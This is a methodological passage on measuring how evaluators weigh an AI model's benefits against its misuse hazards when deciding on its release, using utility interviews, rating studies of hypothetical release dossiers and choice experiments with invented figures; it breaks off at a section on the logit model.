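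The analyst must next make sure that the benefit and hazard scores don't count the same consequence twice. Suppose the benefit includes attacks that defenders prevent with the model, while the hazard is the net change in attacks. Each prevented attack then improves both scores. A less obvious overlap occurs when the benefit score already allows for the chance that an accident forces the developer to withdraw the model. That allowance is an interaction between hazard and benefit, but because it is already in the benefit score, an evaluator who cares about withdrawal would appear to be simply adding the two scores. The analyst can ask evaluators to explain their scores aloud and listen for any consequence that appears in both.

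Levels need concrete words, because "very hazardous" means something different to everyone. For the fishermen who used nets, Keeney set income at $0 to $25,000 a year, working time at 100 days to none, and the river's variety at 1 to 10 species of salmon. A release study might use these invented levels:

| | Worst level (score 0) | Best level (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Users gain nothing over the models they already have | A million programmers repair in hours serious flaws that now take weeks |
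| Safety | Criminals have full use of the model, and reviewers expect ten extra attacks a year costing $100 million each | Reviewers expect no extra attacks |

Evaluators should be able to imagine every combination of benefit and safety. High benefit with low safety could be an open-weights release without safeguards, and low benefit with high safety is holding the model back. Both scores are at their worst if thieves steal the weights before release. The best combination, full benefit with no extra attacks, is an ideal that no current option reaches.

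### Testing independence

To test utility independence, the analyst fixes safety at its best level and asks the evaluator how many programmers would have to benefit for certain to match an even chance of benefiting a million or none. The analyst then asks again with safety at its worst level. An evaluator who answers about 400,000 both times passes the test for this gamble, and a benefit to 400,000 programmers enters the formula as *b* = 0.5. The analyst repeats the test with other gambles on benefit, and with gambles on safety at two levels of benefit.

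Any other factor that might change the trade-off needs to be tested too. Keeney originally included a fourth attribute for the fishermen, the number of boats crowding an area. It failed the test because the fishermen would give up more income to avoid crowding if they fished many days than if they fished few. He dropped it after preliminary analysis suggested that it would hardly affect the evaluation of policies.

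A release study couldn't leave out competitors' behaviour so easily, since some of the commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on it. The analyst can instead run the interview twice, once assuming a competitor has released a similar model and once assuming none has, and estimate separate constants for each case. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, allows for different functions over different regions in this way. He also thinks a formula may be a good approximation even when its conditions hold only roughly.

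### Swing weights

Asking "How important is safety compared with benefit?" is a poor way to get weights, because the question leaves out how much of each is being compared. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* distinguishes importance weights, which come from questions like that, from swing weights, which come from comparing the move from worst to best on one attribute with the same move on another.

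To elicit swing weights, the analyst describes a release with benefits and hazards both at their worst levels and asks which one the evaluator would move to its best level if only one could change. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the evaluator scores the other in proportion. Some versions start with the least important swing. In one offered by the decision-support program Web-HIPRE, the user gives that swing 10 points and then scores the others.

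Suppose the evaluator gives safety 100 points and benefit 25. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but forcing the weights to sum to 1 assumes no interaction between benefit and safety. An evaluator with k_b = 0.10 and k_s = 0.40 would give the same points, yet in the invented case this evaluator prefers a limited release, while holding scores higher under the additive weights.

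*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) argues that analysts often overlook such assumptions. The standard techniques for additive values require two conditions beyond preferential independence, and many published applications don't mention them.

One more swing is enough to check for an interaction. The analyst gives 100 points to raising benefit and safety together, then asks the evaluator to score each one alone. If the evaluator gives 10 to benefit and 40 to safety, the remaining 50 points are the interaction. The analyst can also ask the evaluator to score the benefit swing again with safety already at its best. The answer should be 60, which is the 100 points for both minus the 40 for safety alone.

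These questions have the advantage of not involving probabilities. Morton thinks that questions about gambles require a skill with probabilistic thinking that many people lack, and that many find them confusing and irrelevant. But he also points out that outsiders can observe what someone prefers, not how strongly. The points an evaluator gives to swings are therefore hard to check against anything the evaluator does.

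### Probability questions for k_b and k_s

To find k_b, the analyst offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble:

- the programmers get the full benefit for certain, and criminals certainly have full use of the model;
- with probability p, the programmers get the full benefit and there are no extra attacks; otherwise there is no benefit and criminals have full use of the model.

The analyst varies p until the evaluator finds the two equally good. The gamble's utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The certain outcome's utility is k_b by definition, so k_b equals the p at which the evaluator is indifferent. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives the general principle that, for anyone who follows expected utility theory, every option is as good as some gamble between the best and worst prospects. The option's utility is the probability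 of the best prospect in that gamble.

For k_s, the certain outcome is holding the model back, with no benefit and no extra attacks. The gamble is the same as before.

If the evaluator answers 0.10 and 0.40, the interaction is 1 − 0.10 − 0.40 = 0.50. The answers have to imply choices the evaluator would plausibly make. An evaluator with k_s = 0.40 would give up the safety of holding the model back for a gamble with nearly a 60% chance of the worst outcome. That is believable if the worst outcome is ten expensive cyberattacks a year, but hardly believable if it is a pandemic.

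In the salmon interview, the corresponding question was about a year with full income, 100 days of work and only one species in the river. Hilborn thought fishermen would find that year as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best on everything and a 20% chance of the worst on everything, which made the constant for income 0.80. Keeney got the other two constants, 0.36 for free time and 0.17 for variety, from trade-offs without gambles. For example, earning $7,000 for 100 days of work was as good as earning nothing for no work. The three constants sum to 1.33, so the attributes are partly substitutes. As a check, Keeney asked Hilborn to choose between two even-chance gambles that differed only in how they paired income with working time, and his choice also implied a sum above 1.

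People can't give these probabilities exactly. The table shows what happens in the invented case if each answer is off by 0.10.

| k_b | k_s | Interaction | General release | Limited release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.415 | **0.561** | 0.400 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.480 | **0.609** | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.350 | **0.514** | 0.300 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.480 | **0.541** | 0.300 |
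| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.350 | **0.581** | 0.500 |

Errors in the same direction add up and move the interaction by 0.20, while errors in opposite directions cancel. Limited release ranks first in every row, although the order of general release and holding changes. With k_b at 0.10, holding would rank first only if k_s were above about 0.64. A rough estimate of the interaction from the interview is therefore enough to settle this decision.

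The analyst calculates the interaction by subtracting the two answers from 1, so an error in either answer shifts the interaction by the same amount. If an additive evaluator has true constants of 0.2 and 0.8 but gives both answers 0.10 too low, the evaluator will appear to have an interaction of 0.20. The analyst therefore needs to ask at least one more question, and a release with *b* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5 works well. With constants of 0.10 and 0.40, the multilinear rule gives this release a utility of 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.125 = 0.375, so the evaluator should find it as good as a 37.5% chance of the best on both sides. An additive evaluator should say 50%.

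Some evidence suggests that people can manage such interviews. Keeney (1975) describes one with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that went unused past its legal lifetime. She had no scientific training, but Keeney felt the procedure went very smoothly.

He also reports a study by Yntema and Klem of 20 US Air Force pilots, who judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers estimated a multilinear rule for each pilot, compared its predictions with the pilot's choices in 40 pairs of landings, and found the results satisfactory. The study is a useful precedent because the pilots were professionals judging safety, but they weren't weighing safety against a benefit. A study of release decisions should also test each evaluator's rule against new choices,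 since a rule that fits their interview answers may not predict their later choices.

### Where the scores come from

The constants describe what an evaluator values. Applying them to a release also requires estimates of its benefit and hazard. Morton suggests that different people can provide the estimates and the values, for instance with scientists scoring the options and stakeholders setting the weights. Measurements of the hazard are scarce, so researchers estimate it using structured expert judgement.

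The largest recent exercise is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated severity only for those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

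The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, both estimates fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These numbers are probably too high. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers, and subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

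The study also shows that reducing a distribution to one score can hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, so a hazard score based on the mean would treat them as equal, but the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other. The severity scale also contains trade-offs. It places a million deaths at the same threshold as $100 billion, which values each death at $100,000, less than half of what Jones assumes for a single year of life. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

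For a release decision, the bigger gap is that the study didn't ask how much good AI would do. One risk has "benefits" in its name, but it concerns their possibly unfair distribution. Saeri and colleagues consider a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, but they didn't ask the experts whether any benefit could make up for it. The questions were also about AI in society as a whole, so the answers don't measure how much hazard one more model adds. However, a researcher could use the same format to have experts spread 100 points over five levels of benefit from a particular release.

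Quantitative risk modelling comes closer to assessing a single model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a misuse scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. It estimates these quantities first without AI and then with a model of a given ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If a new model raises the figures to 60 groups, 6 attempts and 8%, the loss is $57.6 million, so the model adds $37.6 million. If the most hazardous option on the list would add $100 million, the safety score for releasing this model is about 0.62, provided that evaluators treat each extra million dollars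 of damage as equally bad.

The inputs come from experts who estimate alone, discuss their answers and then estimate again. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lies between them, and a best guess. A typical task is to estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had a model barely able to solve a particular test problem.

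Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers were paying attention by falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert. The method is also slow, since a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. It probably underestimates total harm when a few enormous losses account for most of it, because the ranges cover uncertainty about the average and not the full spread of outcomes.

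Murray and colleagues model only harm. The same arithmetic would work for benefit if it counted users instead of attackers, and hours saved or flaws repaired instead of damage.

### Answers that ignore the range

Evaluators often give the same weights regardless of the levels the analyst describes. Someone who considers safety "four times as important" may say so whether the worst level is ten extra attacks or two.

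The analyst can detect this by repeating the swing question with a narrower range. Suppose the worst safety level moves from *s* = 0 to *s* = 0.5, and the evaluator originally valued the safety swing at four times the benefit swing. An additive evaluator should now value it at only twice the benefit swing, because the safety swing is half as large. For the multilinear evaluator with constants of 0.10 and 0.40, the safety swing is now worth 0.20 and the benefit swing, which now starts from *s* = 0.5, is worth 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.35, so benefit is the larger swing. An evaluator who still says four to one is ignoring the range. To correct this, the analyst can read out both ends of each scale again and ask what exactly would change, before asking for points.

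Using more than one method also helps. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* found that swing weights and direct ratios of importance were quite consistent but agreed poorly with weights from managers at the US Department of Energy. Pricing out, which puts a money value on each change, disagreed with the other methods but came closest to the managers' weights. Consistent answers can therefore still be wrong, though the managers' weights aren't necessarily right either.

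### Certainty and very small probabilities

People tend to give extra weight to certainty. In the questions for k_b and k_s, one option is always certain, so an evaluator who does this will set p too high in both, and the errors add up. If each answer is 0.10 too high, true constants of 0.10 and 0.40 become 0.20 and 0.50, and the interaction shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30. With the same errors, an additive evaluator would seem to treat benefit and safety as substitutes.

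Evaluators can also misjudge small probabilities. One who treats a 3% chance as if it were 10% will answer 0.03 when the true k_b is 0.10.

The analyst can reduce both problems by replacing the certain outcome with a gamble that gives a 50% chance of that outcome, a 25% chance of the best on both sides, and a 25% chance of the worst on both sides. The evaluator compares this with a second gamble that gives a chance q of the best on both sides and otherwise the worst. When the evaluator is indifferent between the two, q = 0.25 + 0.5k, where k is the constant in question, so constants of 0.10 and 0.40 give answers of 0.30 and 0.45. Neither gamble has a certain outcome, and q always lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The question is more complicated, however, and an error of 0.05 in q becomes an error of 0.10 in k.

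Rewording does not help if the worst level is too extreme. If it is a million deaths, an evaluator may prefer holding until p reaches 0.999. Then k_s is 0.999, which leaves 0.001 for k_b and the interaction together, too little for any interview to divide between them. The worst level should be the most hazardous option that anyone seriously proposes, and the analyst can ask about greater disasters separately. When the hazard itself is a small probability, counts out of a fixed total ("3 in 10,000" against "30 in 10,000") are easier to compare than decimals.

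### Evaluators who refuse to trade

Some evaluators will say that no benefit justifies the worst level of hazard and that no odds would persuade them to gamble on it. If the analyst records their answers as numbers, k_b is 0 because they prefer any chance of escaping the hazard to accepting it for certain, and k_s is 1 because they would never give up safety for a gamble. The interaction is then 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, which misrepresents someone with an absolute limit as an additive evaluator who doesn't care about benefits at all.

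If an evaluator refuses to trade, the analyst can make the worst level gradually less hazardous until the evaluator accepts a trade-off. If that happens at *s* = 0.6, the evaluator has a hard limit there. The analyst should then make 0.6 the new bottom of the safety scale, ask for both constants again, and describe the rule as a hard limit with a multilinear rule above it.

An evaluator who never accepts a trade-off may put safety first at every level and use benefit only to break ties. No utility function of the kind in Abbas's principle can represent these preferences, because no gamble is ever as good as the safer option. The analyst can test for them by offering two options that both carry some risk of catastrophe, such as 10 in 10,000 with a large benefit and 9 in 10,000 with no benefit. An evaluator who puts safety first will choose the lower risk. Someone who chooses the higher risk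 is willing to trade, and probably refused earlier for another reason.

The other reason may be the question itself. A safety reviewer might not want a record of trading lives for revenue, or might think a company has no right to make that choice for the public. Anonymity may ease the worry about records. The moral objection is a view about who should decide, and the analyst should report it as one.

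Evaluators who refuse to state a trade-off should stay in the results. If 12 of 40 refuse and the analyst averages only the other 28, the group will look more tolerant of hazard than it is.

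## Estimating the rule from ratings of hypothetical releases

An evaluator who refuses to say how much benefit would make up for an extra cyberattack may still be willing to read about a hypothetical release and rate it from 0 to 100. With enough of these ratings, an analyst can infer the rule the evaluator uses to combine benefits and hazards, even if the evaluator doesn't know the rule or wouldn't approve of it.

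The researcher writes release dossiers, each describing in about a page what a model would do for its users, what could go wrong and who would have access. The dossiers form a factorial design with at least three levels of benefit and three of safety, and each evaluator rates every dossier more than once. The researcher then plots the mean ratings, tests for an interaction, and checks which rule best predicts the ratings of dossiers left out of the fit.

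### Functional measurement

The psychologist Norman Anderson developed functional measurement, the standard method for analysing such ratings. His *Note on functional measurement and data analysis* (1977) separates three steps between a description and a rating. An evaluator rating a dossier judges how good or bad each part is, combines those judgements into an overall impression, and turns that impression into a mark on the scale. The combination rule is the second step, but the researcher sees only the dossier and the mark.

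Anderson's parallelism theorem connects the marks to the middle step. It makes three assumptions:

- the evaluator adds;
- equal steps on the rating scale represent equal steps in value;
- the description of the benefit doesn't change how the evaluator judges the hazard, or the other way round.

If the researcher plots the ratings against safety, with a separate line for each level of benefit, the lines will then be parallel. The average rating at each level also measures how much the evaluator values that level, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that "medium" benefit lies halfway between low and high.

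Parallel lines are evidence for all three assumptions together, since a failure of any one would usually make the lines spread or bend. Two failures could cancel out, for instance if an evaluator multiplies but is reluctant to give high marks. Anderson, in *Context Effects as Foundation for Unified Theory*, no longer considers such cancellation a serious possibility, because ratings have fitted simple rules in so many areas of psychology. But his examples include judgements of greyness, heaviness and sweetness, and people may use a rating scale differently when the low end stands for thousands of deaths.

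### What each rule looks like on a plot

The evaluator whose interview produced the constants k_b = 0.10 and k_s = 0.40 would give the following ratings if they used the scale evenly and made no errors.

| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| *b* = 0.5 | 5 | 37.5 | 70 |
| *b* = 1 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Gap between top and bottom rows | 10 | 35 | 60 |

The gap widens steadily, so the plot is a fan of straight lines. If extended to the left, the lines meet at *s* = −0.2, the safety level at which benefit would stop affecting this evaluator's ratings. They would meet at *s* = 0 under the simple product and be parallel under the additive rule. When checking that the lines are straight, the analyst should space the safety levels along the axis by their average ratings, because the wrong spacing makes the lines of a true fan look curved.

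Under a hard limit, the lines coincide at every safety level below the limit and separate above it. With only two safety levels, this pattern looks the same as a fan. Three levels can show a bend, and five are better because they allow two levels on each side of the limit.

Evaluators may instead be **averaging**, which Anderson reports is by far the most common rule in his field. An evaluator who averages rates each release at a weighted mean of the values they assign to its benefit and its safety. If the weights are the same for every dossier, the lines are parallel, as they are under adding.

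The researcher can tell averaging from adding by leaving one attribute out of some dossiers. Suppose an evaluator who averages with equal weights values high benefit at 90, low benefit at 30 and medium safety at 60. This evaluator rates dossiers that describe only the benefit at 90 and 30. When the dossiers also describe medium safety, the first rating falls to 75 and the second rises to 45. An evaluator who adds the values would move both ratings in the same direction.

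If the dossier leaves out the hazards, a safety reviewer may assume the worst, especially if the benefits suggest a very capable model. The dossier can explain that the hazard assessment is unfinished, and the researcher can ask afterwards what the reviewer assumed. Leaving out the benefits is probably easier.

A company that pads its dossier with minor benefits would raise its rating from an evaluator who adds, but might lower it from one who averages.

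Averaging can also produce an interaction if the weights vary. Suppose the evaluator values low, medium and high levels of both benefit and safety at 10, 50 and 90, and weights the two equally, except that low safety gets three times the weight of benefit. The gap between high-benefit and low-benefit releases is then 40 points at medium and high safety but only 20 at low safety. The effect of benefit on the rating therefore depends on the hazard, although the evaluator never multiplies. Anderson suspects that unequal weights may explain an experiment on the average loudness of noise bursts, in which the gap between the lines narrowed from 1.30 to 0.86 scale steps. He left the question open because a biased response scale could have the same effect.

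### Writing and presenting the dossiers

Combining three levels of benefit with five of safety gives 15 dossiers. Rating them all in four rounds means 60 ratings, which take two hours at two minutes each. Spreading the rounds over several days, and changing the order and the model names each time, makes it harder for evaluators to repeat their ratings from memory. Few executives would agree to do as many ratings as Anderson's participants sometimes did. In one experiment on shades of grey, each person worked through a 30-cell design ten times, which allowed a separate analysis of every individual.

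Every dossier should state the same facts about competitors, the baseline and how certain the hazard estimate is, unless the study varies them deliberately.

The assumption most likely to fail is that evaluators judge benefit and hazard independently. Since the same skill serves repair and attack, they may not believe a dossier that combines rapid repairs with no extra attacks. They would then give the release with the highest benefit and lowest hazard too low a rating, and the lines could converge even if evaluators simply add benefit and hazard together. The researcher can make low hazard more believable by describing the safeguards and the vetted users in the dossier. After the last round, the researcher should also ask evaluators to rate the hazard of each dossier on its own. If those ratings rise with benefit although the hazard section is the same, disbelief may account for part of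 any interaction.

Evaluators also need room at the ends of the scale. When Anderson's participants lifted cylinders of different sizes and weights and rated their heaviness, the lines were parallel except for one point, which he attributed to an end effect in the scale. Practice dossiers more extreme than any in the study reduce end effects. Anderson's preferred format, a line on which people mark a position, may also discourage them from favouring round numbers.

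### Testing the interaction

Real ratings vary from round to round, so the lines will never be exactly parallel. The corner contrast combines four ratings. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 8 points, the contrast has a standard deviation of 16 points in one round and 8 when averaged over four rounds. That average would clearly show a true contrast of 50 points but could easily miss one of 10.

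The simplest test is to calculate the contrast separately for each round. Suppose one evaluator's four contrasts are 38, 62, 45 and 55. Their mean is 50, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33 to 67. Because the interval excludes zero, this evaluator is very unlikely to be adding on the scale as used. An analysis of variance uses all 15 dossiers, so it can also detect departures from parallel lines that don't show up in the corner dossiers.

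If the test finds no interaction, the evaluator may be adding, or the data may be too noisy to show one. Anderson criticises a 1975 study by Curtis and Mullin for overlooking the possibility of noise. Nine people judged the average loudness of two sounds, the interaction wasn't significant, and Curtis and Mullin concluded that the lines were parallel and the response scale was linear. But their estimate of the scale's curvature had a 95% interval from 0.93 to 2.03, where 1 means no curvature. Anderson observes that researchers can benefit from weak experiments in this kind of work, because failing to find a discrepancy looks like a success for the rule.

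A better approach is to decide in advance how large an interaction can be before it matters. In the invented case, evaluators whose k_b and k_s are in the ratio of one to four hold the model back if they simply add, and still do so unless the interaction exceeds about 18 points on the 100-point scale. An interval for the interaction from −5 to 12 is therefore good enough to treat them as additive for this decision. An interval from −20 to 40 also includes zero, but it is too wide to show whether the interaction would change the decision. Anderson's rule of thumb is that a test has enough power when it finds discrepancies that are statistically significant but too small to matter.

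### Why a high correlation proves little

Researchers often judge a rule by how closely its predictions correlate with the ratings. The best-fitting additive model correlates 0.96 with the ratings in the table above, even though those ratings contain an interaction of 50 points. The correlation is high because the model predicts low ratings for releases with low benefits and high hazards, and high ratings for releases with high benefits and low hazards, as any plausible rule would.

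Anderson reanalysed five experiments whose results were not additive and found that an additive model's predictions still correlated with the results at 0.964 to 0.9997. In one experiment, people judged the average greyness of two chips. The correlation was 0.983, but the plotted lines, which would be parallel if the results were additive, were more than twice as far apart at one end as at the other.

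This helps explain the long success of linear models. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that linear models predicted outcomes better than human judges did, even when researchers had built the models from the judges' own predictions. In these models, each predictor was monotonically related to the outcome, so more of it always moved the outcome in the same direction. *Linear models in decision making* (Dawes and Corrigan, 1974) reviews such applications and likewise attributes the success of linear models to the settings in which people use them. Benefit and safety are predictors of this kind, so an additive model will probably predict release ratings well whatever rule the evaluators follow.

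Comparing two rival models by their correlations with the ratings can also favor the wrong one. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed two sets of ratings without random error. The first set follows a product exactly, but the additive model correlates 0.930 with it and the usual product model only 0.899. The second set is exactly additive, but the product model correlates 0.998 with it and the additive model only 0.933.

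Both comparisons give wrong results because the models use the researcher's number for each level as its actual value. In the multiplicative set, the lines cross at the sixth level of one cue, but the product model requires them to meet at zero. In the additive set, each doubling of a cue adds one point, but the additive model requires equal increases in the cue to add equal amounts. Each rule fits its own data perfectly once the analyst estimates the level values from the ratings.

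Birnbaum had in mind published studies by Hillel Einhorn and Lewis Goldberg. Einhorn found that a product model correlated better than a linear one with the rankings of hypothetical jobs made by 32 of 37 people. Goldberg found that the linear model correlated better for all 29 clinicians who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis. Either conclusion may be right, but the correlations don't establish it.

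### Curved rating scales

An evaluator who spaces marks unevenly can create a false interaction or hide a real one. Anderson describes an experiment by David Weiss in which people judged the average greyness of two chips, both by rating it and by magnitude estimation, in which people choose numbers in proportion to what they perceive. The ratings gave parallel lines, but the magnitude estimates gave lines that spread apart. The two sets of numbers had a curved relationship, so they could not both be equal-interval scales. A release study can compare two response formats in the same way, although a disagreement shows only that at least one scale is curved.

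Computer programs can also search for the rescaling that makes the lines most nearly parallel. The analyst learns more if the lines don't become parallel than if they do, because rescaling can turn even a product of positive scores into a sum. Anderson had six people set a rod to a length halfway between two others, then rescaled their answers to be as additive as possible. The rescaled answers correlated 0.9997 with an additive model, but the lines still converged slightly, by a statistically significant amount. He concluded that people don't simply average the two lengths.

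Anderson also proposes using one judgement to calibrate the scale and another to test the rule. A release study could ask evaluators to rate the combined value of two unrelated releases, such as a translation model and a model for designing batteries. Evaluators would probably add or average the two values, so the analyst can find the rescaling that makes those ratings parallel and apply it to the ratings of single dossiers. Any interaction between benefit and safety that remains after rescaling is unlikely to come from the scale. The method assumes that evaluators use the scale in the same way for pairs as for single releases and see no connection between the two models.

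### Policy capturing: realistic cases

In the 1950s the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues began using regression to describe how people combine uncertain evidence, an approach that became known as policy capturing. They built on the work of Egon Brunswik, who wanted researchers to study judgement in situations like the ones people face. In a policy-capturing study of releases, evaluators would rate perhaps 60 past or plausible releases, with benefits and hazards occurring together as they do in practice. The analyst would then regress the ratings on *b*, *s* and the product *b*·*s*.

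The name "policy capturing" can be confusing here, because "policy" means a person's habits of judgement, not a company's safety policy. A contributor to a newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2022) prefers "judgment analysis" because "we don't capture anything, we analyze judgment". Ray Cooksey used that term in the title of his textbook on the method.

Evaluators find realistic cases believable, and the results cover the kinds of release they have to judge. Correlated attributes in these cases needn't bias the weights of an additive rule. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues that the raw regression weight, the change in rating for each unit of an attribute, stays the same when the correlations between attributes change.

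The interaction is harder to recover. Because benefit and hazard tend to rise together, few real releases will be both very useful and very safe, or both useless and dangerous. Suppose every case lies exactly on the line *s* = 1 − *b*. An evaluator who multiplies then gives each release a value of

b·s = b·(1 − b) = b − b²

Now take an evaluator who adds safety to a benefit term with diminishing returns, 2b − b², and subtracts a constant of 1. On the same line, this evaluator's value is

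(2b − b²) + (1 − b) − 1 = b − b²

The two evaluators agree on every case, so adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. They would disagree about a release that is excellent on both sides, but the study doesn't include one. Real cases won't lie exactly on a line, but the closer they come, the more the estimated interaction depends on a few unusual releases. Birnbaum notes more generally that representative designs can exaggerate how well a seriously wrong model fits and make the model impossible to check.

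The negative correlation between benefit and safety also makes a linear model's predictions more sensitive to errors in its weights. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes argued that linear models predict well even with rough weights, but rough weights work best when the attributes are mostly positively correlated. Suppose an evaluator puts 20% of the weight on benefit and 80% on safety, while the analyst's model weights them equally. If *b* and *s* have equal variance and are uncorrelated, the model's predictions correlate 0.86 with the evaluator's ratings. If *b* and *s* instead have a correlation of −0.9, the figure falls to 0.36.

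The best compromise is probably to estimate the rule from a factorial set of dossiers and test it on realistic cases. If the rule poorly predicts the ratings of the realistic cases, the evaluators may have treated the artificial dossiers as an abstract puzzle.

### Comparing the rules on dossiers left out of the fit

A multilinear model always fits the ratings at least as well as an additive one, because the additive rule is a special case of it. To find out whether the extra term improves predictions, the analyst leaves out one dossier, fits each rule to the others, predicts the missing ratings, and repeats this for every dossier. The analyst has to leave out a dossier's ratings from all four rounds together, because otherwise each rule would be tested on a dossier it had already been fitted to.

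Suppose the dossier with the highest benefit and safety is missing from the error-free table above. An additive model fitted to the other eight ratings predicts 72 for it, whereas a multilinear model predicts the correct 100. The additive model's 28-point error is easy to see, even though its correlation of 0.96 looked excellent.

Distinguishing the simple product from the multilinear rule takes more care. If the analyst includes a constant in the product model that is added to every rating, the model becomes the multilinear rule in another form. The analyst therefore needs to define the bottom of the scale, for example as "as bad as the most hazardous release with no benefit". The simple product then predicts a rating of 0 for withholding the AI model, whereas the multilinear evaluator in the table rates it 40.

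To test for a hard limit, the researcher tries a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring safety levels and fits an additive or multilinear rule to the ratings above it. Ratings alone may miss the limit, because an evaluator can rate one unacceptable release lower than another. The researcher should therefore ask after each rating whether the evaluator would approve the release. An evaluator might give additive ratings but approve no release below *s* = 0.6, and the approvals matter more for a release decision.

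### Pooling evaluators

Averaging the ratings of different people can produce a rule that none of them uses. Here are two invented evaluators and their mean.

| | Low safety, low benefit | Low safety, high benefit | High safety, low benefit | High safety, high benefit | Corner contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who adds | 10 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Evaluator with a hard limit | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
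| Mean | 5 | 25 | 35 | 95 | 40 |

The second evaluator rates every high-hazard release 0 and gives every other release a rating equal to its benefit. The mean ratings have a contrast of 40 and resemble those of an evaluator who multiplies, though neither evaluator does.

Adding a medium level of safety would reveal the hard limit if everyone who had one set it at the same level. But suppose that, in a group of evaluators with hard limits, half accept medium safety and half do not. Their mean ratings at low, medium and high safety are 0, 10 and 20 for low-benefit releases, and 0, 50 and 100 for high-benefit ones. These means fit a simple product exactly, so a researcher who saw only the means would report that the group multiplies benefit by safety, even though every member has a hard limit.

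Pooling evaluators' ratings can also hide interactions. If half the evaluators have an interaction contrast of 30 and the other half have one of −30, the mean is 0 and the group appears to combine benefits and hazards additively.

The analyst should therefore fit the rules to each evaluator separately and count how many evaluators follow each one. If each person gives only a few ratings, a statistical model that sorts evaluators into types can combine information from different evaluators, provided it allows the types to differ in both their rules and their limits. Recruiting more evaluators makes the mean more precise, but it may still not describe any individual evaluator.

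### What a rating study should report

A coding scheme for judgement studies, reproduced by the Brunswik Society, records whether researchers used real or constructed cases, how they combined the cues to form them, and whether the participants had experience of the task. A release study needs these items and several more:

- who the evaluators were, what part they play in real release decisions, and how many declined or dropped out;
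- the full text of the dossiers, how the researchers chose the levels, and the correlation between benefit and safety across the set;
- what the dossiers stated about competitors, safeguards, permitted users and the certainty of the hazard;
- the exact question, the meaning of each end of the scale, and any practice dossiers;
- the number of rounds, the time between them, and how consistent each evaluator was;
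- each evaluator's mean rating for every dossier, in a table or plot;
- each evaluator's interaction with a confidence interval, and the smallest interaction the researchers had decided in advance to treat as important;
- every rule and rescaling the researchers tried, with its prediction error on the dossiers left out;
- the number of evaluators who followed each rule, and the number whom no rule described well.

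## Estimating the rule from choices between releases

In a discrete choice experiment, evaluators choose between hypothetical releases instead of scoring them. This resembles the decision developers face, which is whether to release a model widely, restrict it or hold it back. Evaluators see two or three releases, pick one, and repeat the task with different releases. The analyst then finds the weights and the interaction that make the recorded choices most probable.

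Estimating the rule from choices between releases avoids the problem of unevenly used rating scales, but each answer gives less information and the analysis depends on an assumption about random error.

### Building a choice task

A profile describes one release by giving a level for every attribute. If the attributes are benefit and safety, each with levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, there are nine profiles. A choice task shows two of them side by side, described in words. This format is also called choice-based conjoint analysis. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026), it became standard because it resembles real decisions more closely than rating tasks do.

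Nine profiles make 36 pairs, but only nine of those pairs require a trade-off. In the other 27, one release is at least as good as the other on both attributes, so asking about most of them is wasteful. One or two are still useful for checking that evaluators are reading the questions.

Most studies of release decisions should include a third option, "do not release either". Without it, an evaluator who would refuse both releases still has to pick one, and the researcher can't distinguish that choice from an approval. But an evaluator who always refuses reveals nothing about how they compare the two releases. The researcher can get both answers by asking first which release is better and then whether the evaluator would release it.

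Respondents tire as attributes are added, so Brauner's survey software allows at most six, with up to four levels each. He also warns that people reading tables may look at one or two attributes and ignore the others. A hurried evaluator who reads only the hazard row will appear to put safety first.

### The logit model

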